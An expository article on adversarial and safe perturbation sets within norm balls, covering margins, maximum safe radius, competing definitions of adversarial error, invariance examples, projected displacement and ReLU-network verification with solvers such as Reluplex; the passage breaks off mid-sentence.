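# Adversarial and safe perturbation sets inside a norm ball: definitions and use in robustness proofs

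## What the adversarial set and the safe set are

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) give a wrong label. Robustness verification is the attempt to rule out such changes by mathematical proof. It usually starts from a single input, its correct label, and a limit on the size of the change. The perturbations within the limit form a ball. Those that make the classifier wrong are the adversarial set, and the rest are the safe set. Proving that the classifier is robust at that input means proving that the adversarial set is empty.

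According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that a malicious perturbation, found by solving a minimization problem, can make an input evade support vector machines and neural networks at test time. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers that year. They gave the name "adversarial example" to an input that looks just like a legitimate one but that the model gets wrong.

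### Scores, norms and the ball

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of n numbers. For a greyscale image, these are pixel intensities, commonly scaled to run from 0 to 1. The classifier computes a score f(x, j) for each label j and outputs the label with the highest score. We fix an input x and a reference label y, the label that counts as right. Here y is the true label of x, though some papers use the classifier's prediction at x instead.

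A perturbation δ is another list of n numbers that we add to x. Its ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. Its ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Given a norm p and a radius ε, the norm ball B is the set of all δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε. In two dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball is a square with side 2ε and the ℓ2 ball is a disc.

The ℓ∞ ball is the most common choice, as Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*. Their experiments use radii including 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A radius of 8/255 lets every colour value in a photograph change at once, each by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A radius of 0.5 on MNIST is no longer small, because an attacker can in principle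 turn every pixel the same grey, and then no classifier could do better than guessing. A radius should be given with its norm, because the same perturbation can have different sizes in different norms. If each of n coordinates changes by ε, the perturbation has ℓ∞ norm ε but ℓ2 norm ε√n, which is 28ε for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

Pixel values have a limited range, and many definitions exclude perturbations that push x+δ outside it. For example, in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) consider only inputs whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. This restriction can only remove members from B, so a proof for the full ball also covers the restricted set.

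### The margin and the two sets

The margin measures how far ahead the right label is:

g(δ) = f(x+δ, y) − max over j ≠ y of f(x+δ, j).

If g(δ) is positive, the classifier still gives label y to the perturbed input. If it is negative, some other label has won. If it is zero, label y ties with another, and a tie counts as an error. The adversarial set A and the safe set S are then

A = {δ in B : g(δ) ≤ 0} and S = {δ in B : g(δ) > 0}.

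Every δ in B satisfies exactly one of the two conditions, so A is empty exactly when S = B.

A is also empty exactly when the minimum of g over B is positive. If the minimum is positive, so is every other value, and nothing in B qualifies for A. The converse needs g to be continuous, because a discontinuous function can be positive everywhere on B and still come arbitrarily close to zero. Since B is closed and bounded, a continuous g attains its minimum at some point δ* in B. If A is empty, g(δ*) is positive, so the minimum is positive. Continuity is a mild requirement. Wu and colleagues point out that the usual layers of a neural network (fully connected, convolutional, ReLU, max-pooling, sigmoid, softmax) satisfy the stronger Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the output can change with the input. Verification works with the margin g because it passes through zero continuously at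 a decision boundary, where the label jumps.

We can therefore check whether the adversarial set is empty by checking whether the minimum margin over the ball is positive. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) takes this condition as the canonical form of the problem, then restates it by minimizing only over inputs with a margin of zero or less. If there are no such inputs, the minimum is plus infinity by convention. The restatement lets a verifier ignore the inputs that the classifier gets right.

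With more than two labels, it can help to split A into one set for each label j other than y. Label y fails if any j scores at least as high, so A is the union of the sets where f(x+δ, y) − f(x+δ, j) ≤ 0. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) states robustness in this pairwise form, requiring the difference to be above zero for every point of the ball and every j. A verifier can check the labels j one at a time, but it must prove the condition for all of them.

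Papers differ on how to treat ties, where the score is exactly on the boundary. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, assume that a tie flips the label, which is the convention here. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) treats a margin of zero as correct. The choice usually moves only the edge of A from one set to the other, but it changes the robustness result when the minimum of g is exactly zero.

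### The maximum safe radius

Raising ε adds perturbations to B and removes none. The sign of g(δ) does not depend on ε, so a perturbation that is adversarial at one radius is adversarial at every larger one, and A can only grow. A proof that A is empty at radius 0.3 therefore also shows that A is empty at radius 0.2.

If any adversarial perturbation exists, there is also one with the smallest norm. Suppose a sequence in A converges to a point δ*. Every term has norm at most ε, so δ* does too. Every term also has g ≤ 0, so g(δ*) ≤ 0 because g is continuous. Therefore δ* is in A, which shows that A is closed. A is also bounded because it lies inside B, and the norm attains its minimum on any nonempty closed and bounded set.

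That lowest value, r, is the maximum safe radius of x. A is empty exactly when ε is below r, since the ball first contains an adversarial perturbation at ε = r. If the classifier is already wrong at x, then δ = 0 is adversarial and r = 0. If no perturbation of any size brings g down to zero, r is infinite.

Wu and colleagues define the maximum safe radius in the same way, as the smallest distance from the input to an adversarial example. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines it slightly differently, as the largest ε for which every point of the ball keeps the label. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives much the same definition for the "maximum radius of a safe norm ball". A largest such ε exists if ties count as correct and the safe radii are bounded. If ties count as errors, there is no largest ε, because every radius below r is safe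 but r itself is not. The two definitions usually give the same number, but they can differ where g touches zero without going below it.

### A linear example

Let a perturbation have two coordinates, δ₁ and δ₂, and let the margin be

g(δ) = 1 + 2δ₁ − δ₂.

The unperturbed input has margin 1, so the classifier labels it correctly. Decreasing δ₁ or increasing δ₂ lowers the margin. In the ℓ∞ ball, each can change by up to ε independently, so the worst point is the corner (−ε, ε), where g = 1 − 2ε − ε = 1 − 3ε. This reaches zero at ε = 1/3, which is the safe radius in ℓ∞.

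The ℓ2 ball limits the two coordinates jointly, through the length of the perturbation. A step of a given length reduces a linear function most when it points directly against the gradient, here w = (2, −1), whose length is √5. A step of length ε in that direction lowers g from 1 to 1 − ε√5, so the safe radius is 1/√5, about 0.447. The smallest adversarial perturbation is (−2/5, 1/5), where g = 1 − 4/5 − 1/5 = 0.

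Both results are cases of one formula. For a linear margin g(δ) = b + w·δ with b > 0, Hölder's inequality gives w·δ ≥ −‖w‖q ‖δ‖p, where q is fixed by 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some δ of every length attains equality. The norm ‖·‖q is the dual of ‖·‖p. The minimum of g over the ball is therefore b − ε‖w‖q, and (as long as w is not zero)

r = b / ‖w‖q.

The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values, which is 3 for w = (2, −1). The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself. The formula is also useful beyond linear classifiers, because several verifiers first bound a network above and below with linear functions, whose minimum over a norm ball has a closed form, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang note.

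The shape of A in the ℓ∞ case is easy to follow as the radius grows:

| ℓ∞ radius ε | Minimum of g | Adversarial set A | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | empty | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0 | the corner (−1/3, 1/3) | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | a triangle at the corner | 1/64 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | a triangle at the corner | 1/16 |

At ε = 0.5, the condition g ≤ 0 becomes δ₂ ≥ 1 + 2δ₁. Within the square, A is therefore the triangle with corners (−0.5, 0), (−0.5, 0.5) and (−0.25, 0.5), which has area 1/16. The square has area 1, so fifteen sixteenths of the permitted perturbations are harmless, but the classifier still fails the worst-case test because A is not empty. In the row for ε = 1/3, A is a single point. A random draw from the square would hit it with probability zero, but it still makes a proof of robustness impossible.

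Whether a ball contains adversarial perturbations also depends on the norm. At radius 0.4, the ℓ∞ ball contains some, but the ℓ2 ball contains none because the safe radius in the ℓ2 norm is 0.447.

Fawzi and colleagues describe a linear classifier that is always right but still fragile. Their images show one vertical or one horizontal line, and every pixel is brighter by a small amount a in the vertical class and darker by a in the horizontal class. A classifier that sums the pixels and ignores the line's direction separates the classes perfectly. With n pixels, its margin is a√n and each weight has size 1/√n, so the formula gives a safe radius of a√n in ℓ2 and a in ℓ∞. For four-pixel images with a = 0.05, these radii are 0.1 and 0.05. Brau and colleagues conclude more generally that ease of proof and robustness are independent, since a linear classifier is trivial to certify but has small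 certified radii if its margins are small.

### Proof and refutation

There is no known formula like b/‖w‖q for a deep network, and computing the exact adversarial set is usually infeasible. Verifiers and attacks instead use two one-sided rules that don't require the exact set.

An outer approximation of A is any set that contains A. If an outer approximation is empty, A is also empty, so the classifier is robust at x for that norm and radius. A single member of A is enough to refute robustness.

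Suppose a verifier can establish only the lower bound h(δ) = 0.8 + 2δ₁ − δ₂ on the margin g(δ) in the linear example. Since h is never above g, every δ with g(δ) ≤ 0 also has h(δ) ≤ 0, so the set where h ≤ 0 is an outer approximation of A. In ℓ∞ that set is empty for every radius below 0.8/3, about 0.267, which proves robustness at those radii. At radius 0.3, h falls to −0.1 at one corner of the ball, so the outer approximation is no longer empty, although A still is. The verifier then cannot determine whether the example is robust at that radius, though a tighter bound might allow it to.

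An outer approximation of A is useful even when the proof fails, because every point of B outside it is certainly safe. Those points form an inner approximation of S. At radius 0.5, the set where h ≤ 0 is a triangle that covers 12.25% of the square, so the remaining 87.75% belongs to S. S actually covers 93.75% of the square.

Evaluating g at the corner (−0.4, 0.4) gives −0.2, which proves that the adversarial set is nonempty at radius 0.4 and every larger radius. Failing to find a member doesn't prove that the set is empty. At radius 0.4, a uniformly random point of the square is adversarial with probability 1/64, so a hundred independent draws would all miss about one time in five.

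Researchers in formal verification state the same rules in terms of logic. A solver returns SAT if some permitted input breaks the desired property and UNSAT if none does. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a toy network whose output should never be negative when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The input (1, 0) produces 5 and −1 in the hidden layer, ReLU replaces the −1 with 0, and the output is −5. The answer is therefore SAT, because one violation is enough regardless of what the network outputs for other inputs.

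The two rules also give lower and upper bounds on the safe radius r. In the linear example, the bound h shows that r is at least 0.267, and the adversarial corner at radius 0.4 shows that r is at most 0.4. Brau and colleagues observe that a procedure that can always decide whether A is empty at a given radius can close the gap by bisection, since A never shrinks as ε grows. The exact value of r may not matter in applications. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that although certificates often come as radii, certifying a point ultimately means comparing that radius with one chosen in advance.

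### Other names for the same sets

The literature has no settled names for A and S. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) called a network "safe" at an input when its decision is robust throughout a region around that input. Wu and colleagues come closest to the definitions above. They define the set of all adversarial examples within a given distance and call a decision safe when that set is empty. For a fixed x, their set is A shifted by x, because it contains the perturbed inputs x+δ rather than the perturbations δ.

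Papers on general safety properties use the terms "violation points" (Marzari and colleagues) or "unsafe region" (*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). In these papers, the permitted inputs need not form a ball around a particular input and may be all the sensor readings that a controller could meet in some situation.

"Safe region" is the term that needs the most care, because papers use it for different kinds of sets. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes verification as marking out safe regions that exclude the adversarial ones within a ball around one reference point, so the phrase there amounts to a set of perturbations like S. In *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017), safe regions are parts of the whole input space, which a clustering method proposes and a verifier confirms or refutes. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural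 Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) also uses the term for parts of a property's input domain. In *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019), the safe region is a set that the network's outputs must stay within.

Two other terms resemble S or A but refer to different sets. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) defines a "robust set" of perturbations that the defender adds. A perturbation belongs to this set if, once it is added, no attack of size up to ε can change the label. For a linear margin in ℓ2, that means g(δ) ≥ ε‖w‖₂, which is stricter than the condition g(δ) > 0 that defines S. Shaeiri and colleagues use the letter S for the "set of feasible adversarial perturbations", which is the entire ball B, including the harmless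 perturbations.

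## Which changes of label count as errors

The adversarial set A uses one reference label y for every perturbed input in the ball. This is reasonable only if no permitted perturbation changes the correct label. If one does, a classifier that still outputs y at x+δ is wrong. Researchers have therefore defined adversarial perturbations in several ways, which often but not always give the same set.

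### Three definitions

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier outputs at x, and c(x) for the true label of x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare f(x+δ) with:

- Prediction change: f(x+δ) ≠ f(x).
- Corrupted instance: f(x+δ) ≠ c(x).
- Error region: f(x+δ) ≠ c(x+δ).

A is the corrupted-instance set, because y is the true label of x. The name comes from the idea that the classifier receives a corrupted copy of x and should still recover the original's label. The prediction-change definition instead uses the classifier's own prediction at x as the reference label. Under the error-region definition, δ counts as adversarial exactly when x+δ lies in the error region E, the set of all inputs the classifier mislabels.

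Suppose the input is a single number. Its true label is "high" from 5 upwards and "low" below 5, but the classifier answers "high" only above 6. It is therefore wrong on every number from 5 to 6 and right everywhere else. The three definitions give these sets:

| Definition | x = 5.5, ε = 1 | x = 6.5, ε = 1 | x = 6.5, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 0.5 < δ ≤ 1 | −1 ≤ δ ≤ −0.5 | −2 ≤ δ ≤ −0.5 |
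| Corrupted instance | −1 ≤ δ ≤ 0.5 | −1 ≤ δ ≤ −0.5 | −2 ≤ δ ≤ −0.5 |
| Error region | −0.5 ≤ δ ≤ 0.5 | −1 ≤ δ ≤ −0.5 | −1.5 ≤ δ ≤ −0.5 |

At x = 5.5 the classifier is already wrong, and all three sets differ. The prediction-change set contains exactly the perturbations that correct the mistake. The corrupted-instance set includes perturbations below −0.5, which bring the input under 5, where "low" is the right answer.

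The three definitions give the same set when the classifier is right at x and the true label is constant on the ball. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition truth proximity. At x = 6.5 the classifier is right, so f(x) = c(x) and the prediction-change and corrupted-instance sets are the same. The error-region set matches them at radius 1, where truth proximity holds. Truth proximity fails at radius 2 because the ball reaches below 5, where the true label changes.

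A proof that uses the wrong reference label can be misleading. At x = 5.5 and radius 0.4, the classifier outputs "low" throughout the ball, so the prediction-change set is empty even though every output is wrong.

If the classifier is instead perfect and switches at 5, its error-region set is empty for every input and radius. But at x = 5.5 and ε = 1, the other two definitions still count every δ below −0.5 as adversarial. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it never counts a correct answer as an error. They also mention a stricter version by Suggala and colleagues, which requires f(x+δ) to differ from both c(x) and c(x+δ). With only two labels, this version counts errors only where the true label has stayed the same.

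### Constant in the ball and exact in the ball

Learning theory has its own names for two of these definitions. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, study inputs that are strings of n bits, with distance measured by the number of bits that differ (the Hamming distance). They define two kinds of robust risk for an input x drawn from the data distribution:

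- Constant in the ball: the probability that some z within distance ρ of x has f(z) ≠ c(x).
- Exact in the ball: the probability that some z within distance ρ of x has f(z) ≠ c(z).

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) notes that the constant version corresponds to the corrupted-instance definition and the exact version to the error-region definition. Neither risk is always larger. For example, a classifier that labels every data point correctly and keeps that label throughout the ball around it has no constant-in-the-ball risk, but it has exact-in-the-ball risk if the true label changes within one of those balls.

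The constant version is much easier to evaluate because it needs only the classifier and one true label per input, which an ordinary test set supplies. The exact version needs true labels throughout the ball, including for inputs that nobody has labelled.

Under the constant version, even the true labelling can have nonzero risk. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, gives the example of a rule that answers "true" when k particular bits are all 1. Take k = 3, uniformly random inputs and an attacker who can flip one bit. The attacker can change the rule's answer if all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8, or if exactly one of them is 0, which has probability 3/8. The true rule therefore has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1/2. A classifier that always answers "false" has a risk of only 1/8, so minimizing this risk would favour it over the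 true rule. Once the ball covers the whole input space, zero risk requires a constant classifier under the constant version and a classifier that is correct on every input under the exact version.

Under the exact version, training data may not be enough to determine which label changes are errors. Suppose the true label is either the first bit or the second bit, and the two bits are equal in every input that the distribution produces. No training sample can show which rule is right, but the rules disagree when an attacker flips one of those bits. Gourdeau and colleagues show that any classifier has an exact-in-the-ball risk of at least 1/2 under one of the two rules. They extend the argument to prove that, without assumptions about the distribution, no non-trivial class of rules can be learned efficiently in this sense from random examples alone. Gourdeau contrasts this with a positive result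 by Montasser and colleagues for the constant version.

She advises choosing according to the problem. The constant version suits data whose classes lie far apart, such as boats and dogs in CIFAR-10. It suits MNIST less well, because a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8.

### How much the choice changes measured robustness

Diochnos and colleagues worked out the difference for rules of the same "all these bits are 1" kind, which they call monotone conjunctions. Inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits, and robustness is the average number of bits that an attacker must flip to succeed. If the learned rule lists k bits and the true rule lists m, the results are:

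- Prediction change: exactly k/2 + 2^(−k).
- Corrupted instance: between k/4 and k + 1/2.
- Error region: between min(k, m)/16 and min(k, m) + 1, or infinite if the two rules are identical.

The prediction-change value comes from counting the bits an attacker must flip. On a random input, about half of the k listed bits are 0, and the attacker must flip all of the 0s to turn "false" into "true". If the answer is already "true", which has probability 2^(−k), one flip is enough. The error region contains the inputs on which the two rules disagree, and reaching it can take far fewer flips when the true rule is short.

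They then tested a standard learning algorithm, FIND-S, with n = 100 and 7,232 training examples, averaging over 500 runs for each of 30 sizes of the true rule. FIND-S starts with all 100 bits on its list and removes a bit whenever that bit is 0 in an example labelled "true". When the true rule has 20 or more bits, a random example is almost never "true", so the list usually keeps all 100 bits. Prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness are then both about 50 flips, while error-region robustness is only about m/2, or 10 flips for a true rule of 20 bits.

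In that case the easier definitions overstate robustness about fivefold, even though the learned rule is wrong on fewer than one random input in 10,000. The gap depends on the learning algorithm, and the three measures gave nearly the same values for a second algorithm that produces short rules. Diochnos and colleagues also use the error-region definition to derive limits on the robustness of any classifier under this distribution.

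### When a certificate proves an error

Suppose a verifier has proved that A is empty at x, but the ball contains a perturbation that changes the true class. The certificate then guarantees an error, because the classifier still outputs y at the perturbed input. When A is empty, the error-region set consists of exactly those δ in the ball for which c(x+δ) ≠ y.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call a perturbed input an invariance adversarial example if the perturbation is within the norm limit and changes the true label to another valid class, but the classifier's prediction stays the same. One of their examples turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that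 classifiers trained for norm-ball robustness were more vulnerable to such examples than undefended classifiers.

To produce these examples automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took an MNIST test image and searched for the closest image of a different class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved the original towards it within the norm limit. They made 100 images this way for the ℓ∞ norm and 100 for the ℓ0 "norm", which counts changed pixels. One author also altered 50 test images by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the limit.

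Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

| Attack | Images whose human label changed |
|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 0% |
| ℓ0, automatic | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

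They next ran several classifiers on the automatically generated images whose human label had changed. At ε = 0.3, an undefended network's output matched the new human label on 33% of the images. The output of a network trained on attacked images at that radius matched on none. In a series of networks trained at increasing radii, those with larger radii matched the human labels less often.

They also tested a classifier by Zhang and colleagues with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at ε = 0.4. On all 100 images altered automatically at that radius, including the unsuccessful ones, it kept the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it used the original label as the reference for images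 that people read as different digits.

A classifier can have high certified accuracy despite this, because the test set contains few of the images that would expose the problem. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned, so features that are weak predictors of digits in general can still predict the label. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even with noise of size 0.4.

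The human study covers only MNIST, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was the only vision task with classifiers robust at large radii. They argue that natural images have the same problem. In one ImageNet photograph, a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm leaves the bird recognizable. For CIFAR-10, they cite evidence that ℓ∞ perturbations of size 25/255 can reliably fool human labellers, a smaller radius than the 32/255 for which Shaeiri and colleagues tried to train classifiers.

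### Smaller balls

One response is to shrink the ball until ε is smaller than the distance from x to the nearest input of another class, so that the true label is constant on the ball. A certificate that the classifier outputs this label throughout the ball then rules out every error there, under both the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions.

Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest input of another class. If the norm does not match human judgement, some inputs farther away than ε* still belong to the class of x, such as a photograph with heavy but harmless noise. A ball of radius less than ε* leaves these inputs out, so a classifier that is constant on the ball may still get them wrong. A ball of radius ε* or more contains an input of another class, so a classifier that gives the whole ball one label must make an error. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no radius avoids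 both problems.

Choosing a better distance is hard in general. Tramèr and colleagues show that constructing a distance that always places inputs of the same class closer than inputs of other classes is as hard as the classification task, because labelling each input like its nearest labelled neighbour would then give a perfect classifier.

They also added small rotations and shifts to the attacks used in training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

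### Shaping the set to the data

Another reply is to replace the ball with a set that extends further in harmless directions than in harmful ones. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) does this with a measure called projected displacement (PD). PD gives each perturbation a threat value that depends on its size, its direction and the input.

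The exact version assumes that the true labels are known everywhere. A direction u, which is a vector of ℓ2 length 1, is unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the true label. Let s(u) be the distance that an input can move from x along u before its true label first changes. The component of δ along u is the dot product δ·u, and its threat in that direction is

max(δ·u, 0) / s(u).

The PD threat of δ is the supremum of these values over all unsafe directions. Every perturbation that changes the true label has a threat above 1. This is because, when u is the direction of δ, δ·u is the length of δ, and s(u) is smaller than that length since the label changes before the full perturbation is applied. A perfect classifier is therefore robust to all perturbations with threat at most 1, but not generally to all perturbations in a norm ball.

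In practice nobody knows s(u), so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate it from training images:

1. For each class other than that of x, select 50 representative training images.
2. Treat the direction from x to each of these images as unsafe.
3. Assume that the true label changes halfway, so that s(u) is half the distance from x to the image.
4. Take the largest threat over these directions.

The halfway assumption is a heuristic. Using the full distance instead would give a value below 1 to a perturbation that stops just short of another class's image, even though the perturbed image already shows that class.

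For example, suppose the only representative image lies 10 units from x along the first of two coordinates, so s(u) = 5. The perturbation (4, 0) has threat 0.8, and (6, 0) has threat 1.2. The perturbations (−6, 0) and (0, 6) have the same ℓ2 norm as (6, 0) but zero threat. The set of perturbations with threat at most 1 is the half-plane δ₁ ≤ 5, and with more images it becomes an intersection of half-spaces. This set is convex, and if a perturbation falls outside it, an attack can scale the perturbation down to return to the set.

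The estimate wrongly assigns a low threat to a direction that changes the class but is poorly aligned with the directions to the selected images. The guarantee for a perfect classifier applies only to the exact version.

Muthukumar and colleagues tested whether PD separates safe from unsafe perturbations on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The safe perturbations came from applying 150 common corruptions, such as blur, noise, fog and compression at five levels of severity, to 5,000 validation images. The unsafe perturbations were differences between two images of different classes. Many of the corruptions were as large in ℓ∞ as the unsafe perturbations, so any ℓ∞ limit that excluded the unsafe perturbations also excluded many safe ones. A PD limit could exclude the unsafe perturbations while admitting most of the corruptions.

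DreamSim, a neural network trained on human judgements of image similarity, also separated them. However, such learned measures are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attack, and the sets they define are not convex.

The second experiment measured the robust accuracy of published classifiers against perturbations within both an ℓ∞ limit and a PD limit of 16/255. At this PD limit, a perturbation can move x only about 3% of the way towards any of the selected images.

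| Classifier | Accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit | Accuracy under both limits |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

Higher numbers are expected here, because adding a limit can only remove perturbations. The change in ranking, which puts XCiT-L12 ahead of ViT-S-ConvStem, is more informative. The attack used here searched the ℓ∞ ball first and then moved its result into the PD set, so an attack designed for both limits could find more errors.

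### Text

Text needs a different kind of perturbation set, because a word has no numerical value that an attacker could shift by 8/255. Gourdeau notes that robust risk can use any rule that assigns each input a set of permitted alternatives. For text, a common choice is every sentence made by replacing at most k words, each with a substitute from a fixed list. For a 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word and k = 2, the set has 4,851 members including the original, and a program can check them all. If all 20 words may change, the set has more than 10^15 members.

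Limiting the number of changed words does not ensure that the true label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues point to work by Kaushik and colleagues, who asked people to change the meaning of a document with as few edits as possible. In a film review, replacing the single word "good" with "bad" can change the true label. The list of allowed substitutes therefore has to exclude words that would change the true label.

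## The exact shape of the adversarial set in a ReLU network

When the margin is linear, the adversarial set A is the part of the ball on one side of a hyperplane. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the same is true within each linear region, and A is the union of these parts over all the regions.

### One polytope for each activation pattern

A ReLU unit computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is on if z is positive, when it outputs z, and off if z is negative, when it outputs 0. At z = 0 both cases give the same output, so we can count the unit as either. The activation pattern of an input is the list of units that are on.

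When the pattern of on and off units is fixed, each unit that is on outputs its input z, and each unit that is off outputs zero. Each layer is then an affine function of the previous one, so every score has the form b + w·δ, where b and w depend on the pattern.

For a given pattern and competing label j, a perturbation belongs to A if it satisfies three groups of inequalities:

- −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every coordinate i, which describes the ℓ∞ ball.
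- z ≥ 0 for every unit that is on, and z ≤ 0 for every unit that is off.
- f(x+δ, y) − f(x+δ, j) ≤ 0.

These constraints are all linear in δ, so their solutions form a polytope, a bounded convex set with flat sides, which may be empty. Every perturbation in A produces some activation pattern and gives some other label j a score at least as high as the correct label's, so A is the union of these polytopes. A network with k ReLU units and L labels has at most 2^k (L − 1) such polytopes.

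Many activation patterns match no input. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), a network with m layers, at most n units in each hidden layer and d input coordinates has at most on the order of n^((m−1)d) linear regions. With two input coordinates and one hidden layer, that is about n² regions, compared with 2^n possible patterns. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the exponent is so large that the bound is not useful in practice.

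For an ℓ2 ball, the condition ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε replaces the first group of inequalities. Each piece of A is still convex but can have a curved side where the ball's surface bounds it. Checking whether a piece is empty involves a quadratic constraint as well as linear ones.

### A network with two units

Consider two perturbation coordinates and the margin

g(δ) = 1 − ReLU(δ₁ + δ₂) − ReLU(δ₁ − δ₂).

The unperturbed input has margin 1. Two units allow four patterns, and g is linear on each:

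| Units on | Where the pattern holds | Margin there | Condition for δ to be in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | −δ₁ ≤ δ₂ ≤ δ₁ | 1 − 2δ₁ | δ₁ ≥ 1/2 |
| first only | δ₂ ≥ δ₁ and δ₂ ≥ −δ₁ | 1 − δ₁ − δ₂ | δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 1 |
| second only | δ₂ ≤ δ₁ and δ₂ ≤ −δ₁ | 1 − δ₁ + δ₂ | δ₁ − δ₂ ≥ 1 |
| neither | δ₁ ≤ δ₂ ≤ −δ₁ | 1 | none qualifies |

Each piece of A combines the second and fourth columns with the limits −ε ≤ δ₁ ≤ ε and −ε ≤ δ₂ ≤ ε.

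Checking each piece gives the safe radius. With both units on, δ₁ must be at least 1/2. With only the first unit on, δ₁ ≤ δ₂, so 1 ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 2δ₂ and δ₂ must be at least 1/2. With only the second on, δ₂ must be at most −1/2 by symmetry. So no perturbation with ℓ∞ norm below 1/2 is adversarial. The perturbation (1/2, 0) has margin 0, so the ℓ∞ safe radius is exactly 1/2.

At ε = 1/2, A is the whole right-hand edge of the square. At ε = 0.75 it has three full-sized pieces:

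- a trapezoid with corners (0.5, −0.5), (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.75) and (0.75, −0.75), where both units are on;
- a triangle with corners (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.75), where only the first is on;
- the reflection of that triangle below the horizontal axis, where only the second is on.

Together the pieces form a bracket around the safe region. The corners (0.25, 0.75) and (0.25, −0.75) belong to A, but the point halfway between them, (0.25, 0), has margin 0.5 and is safe. A is therefore not convex, although each piece is, so no single set of linear inequalities in δ can describe it.

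The ℓ2 safe radius is also 1/2, but at that radius A is the single point (1/2, 0). At radius 0.6, A is the part of the disc to the right of the line δ₁ = 1/2, with one straight side and one curved side. The other two pieces are empty until the radius reaches 1/√2, about 0.707.

### Searching all the pieces at once

A verifier could test every pattern with a linear program, which finds a point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities or shows that none exists. With 300 units there are about 2 × 10^90 patterns, so testing each one is feasible only for tiny networks. Solvers instead treat the whole network as one constraint problem and rule out many patterns at once.

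For the two-unit network, that problem asks for numbers δ₁, δ₂, z₁, z₂, v₁ and v₂ such that

- −ε ≤ δ₁ ≤ ε and −ε ≤ δ₂ ≤ ε;
- z₁ = δ₁ + δ₂ and z₂ = δ₁ − δ₂;
- v₁ = ReLU(z₁) and v₂ = ReLU(z₂);
- v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1.

The last line is g(δ) ≤ 0 rearranged. Any solution to the constraints contains a member of A, and if there is no solution, A is empty. Every line except the third is linear.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver for problems of this form. It is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether logical formulas about numbers can hold. It gives each unit a pair of variables, like z and v above, and extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. During the search, variables can break their limits and pairs can break the rule v = ReLU(z), and the solver repairs these violations one at a time. If it has repaired the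 same pair five times, it splits the problem into one case with the unit on and another with the unit off.

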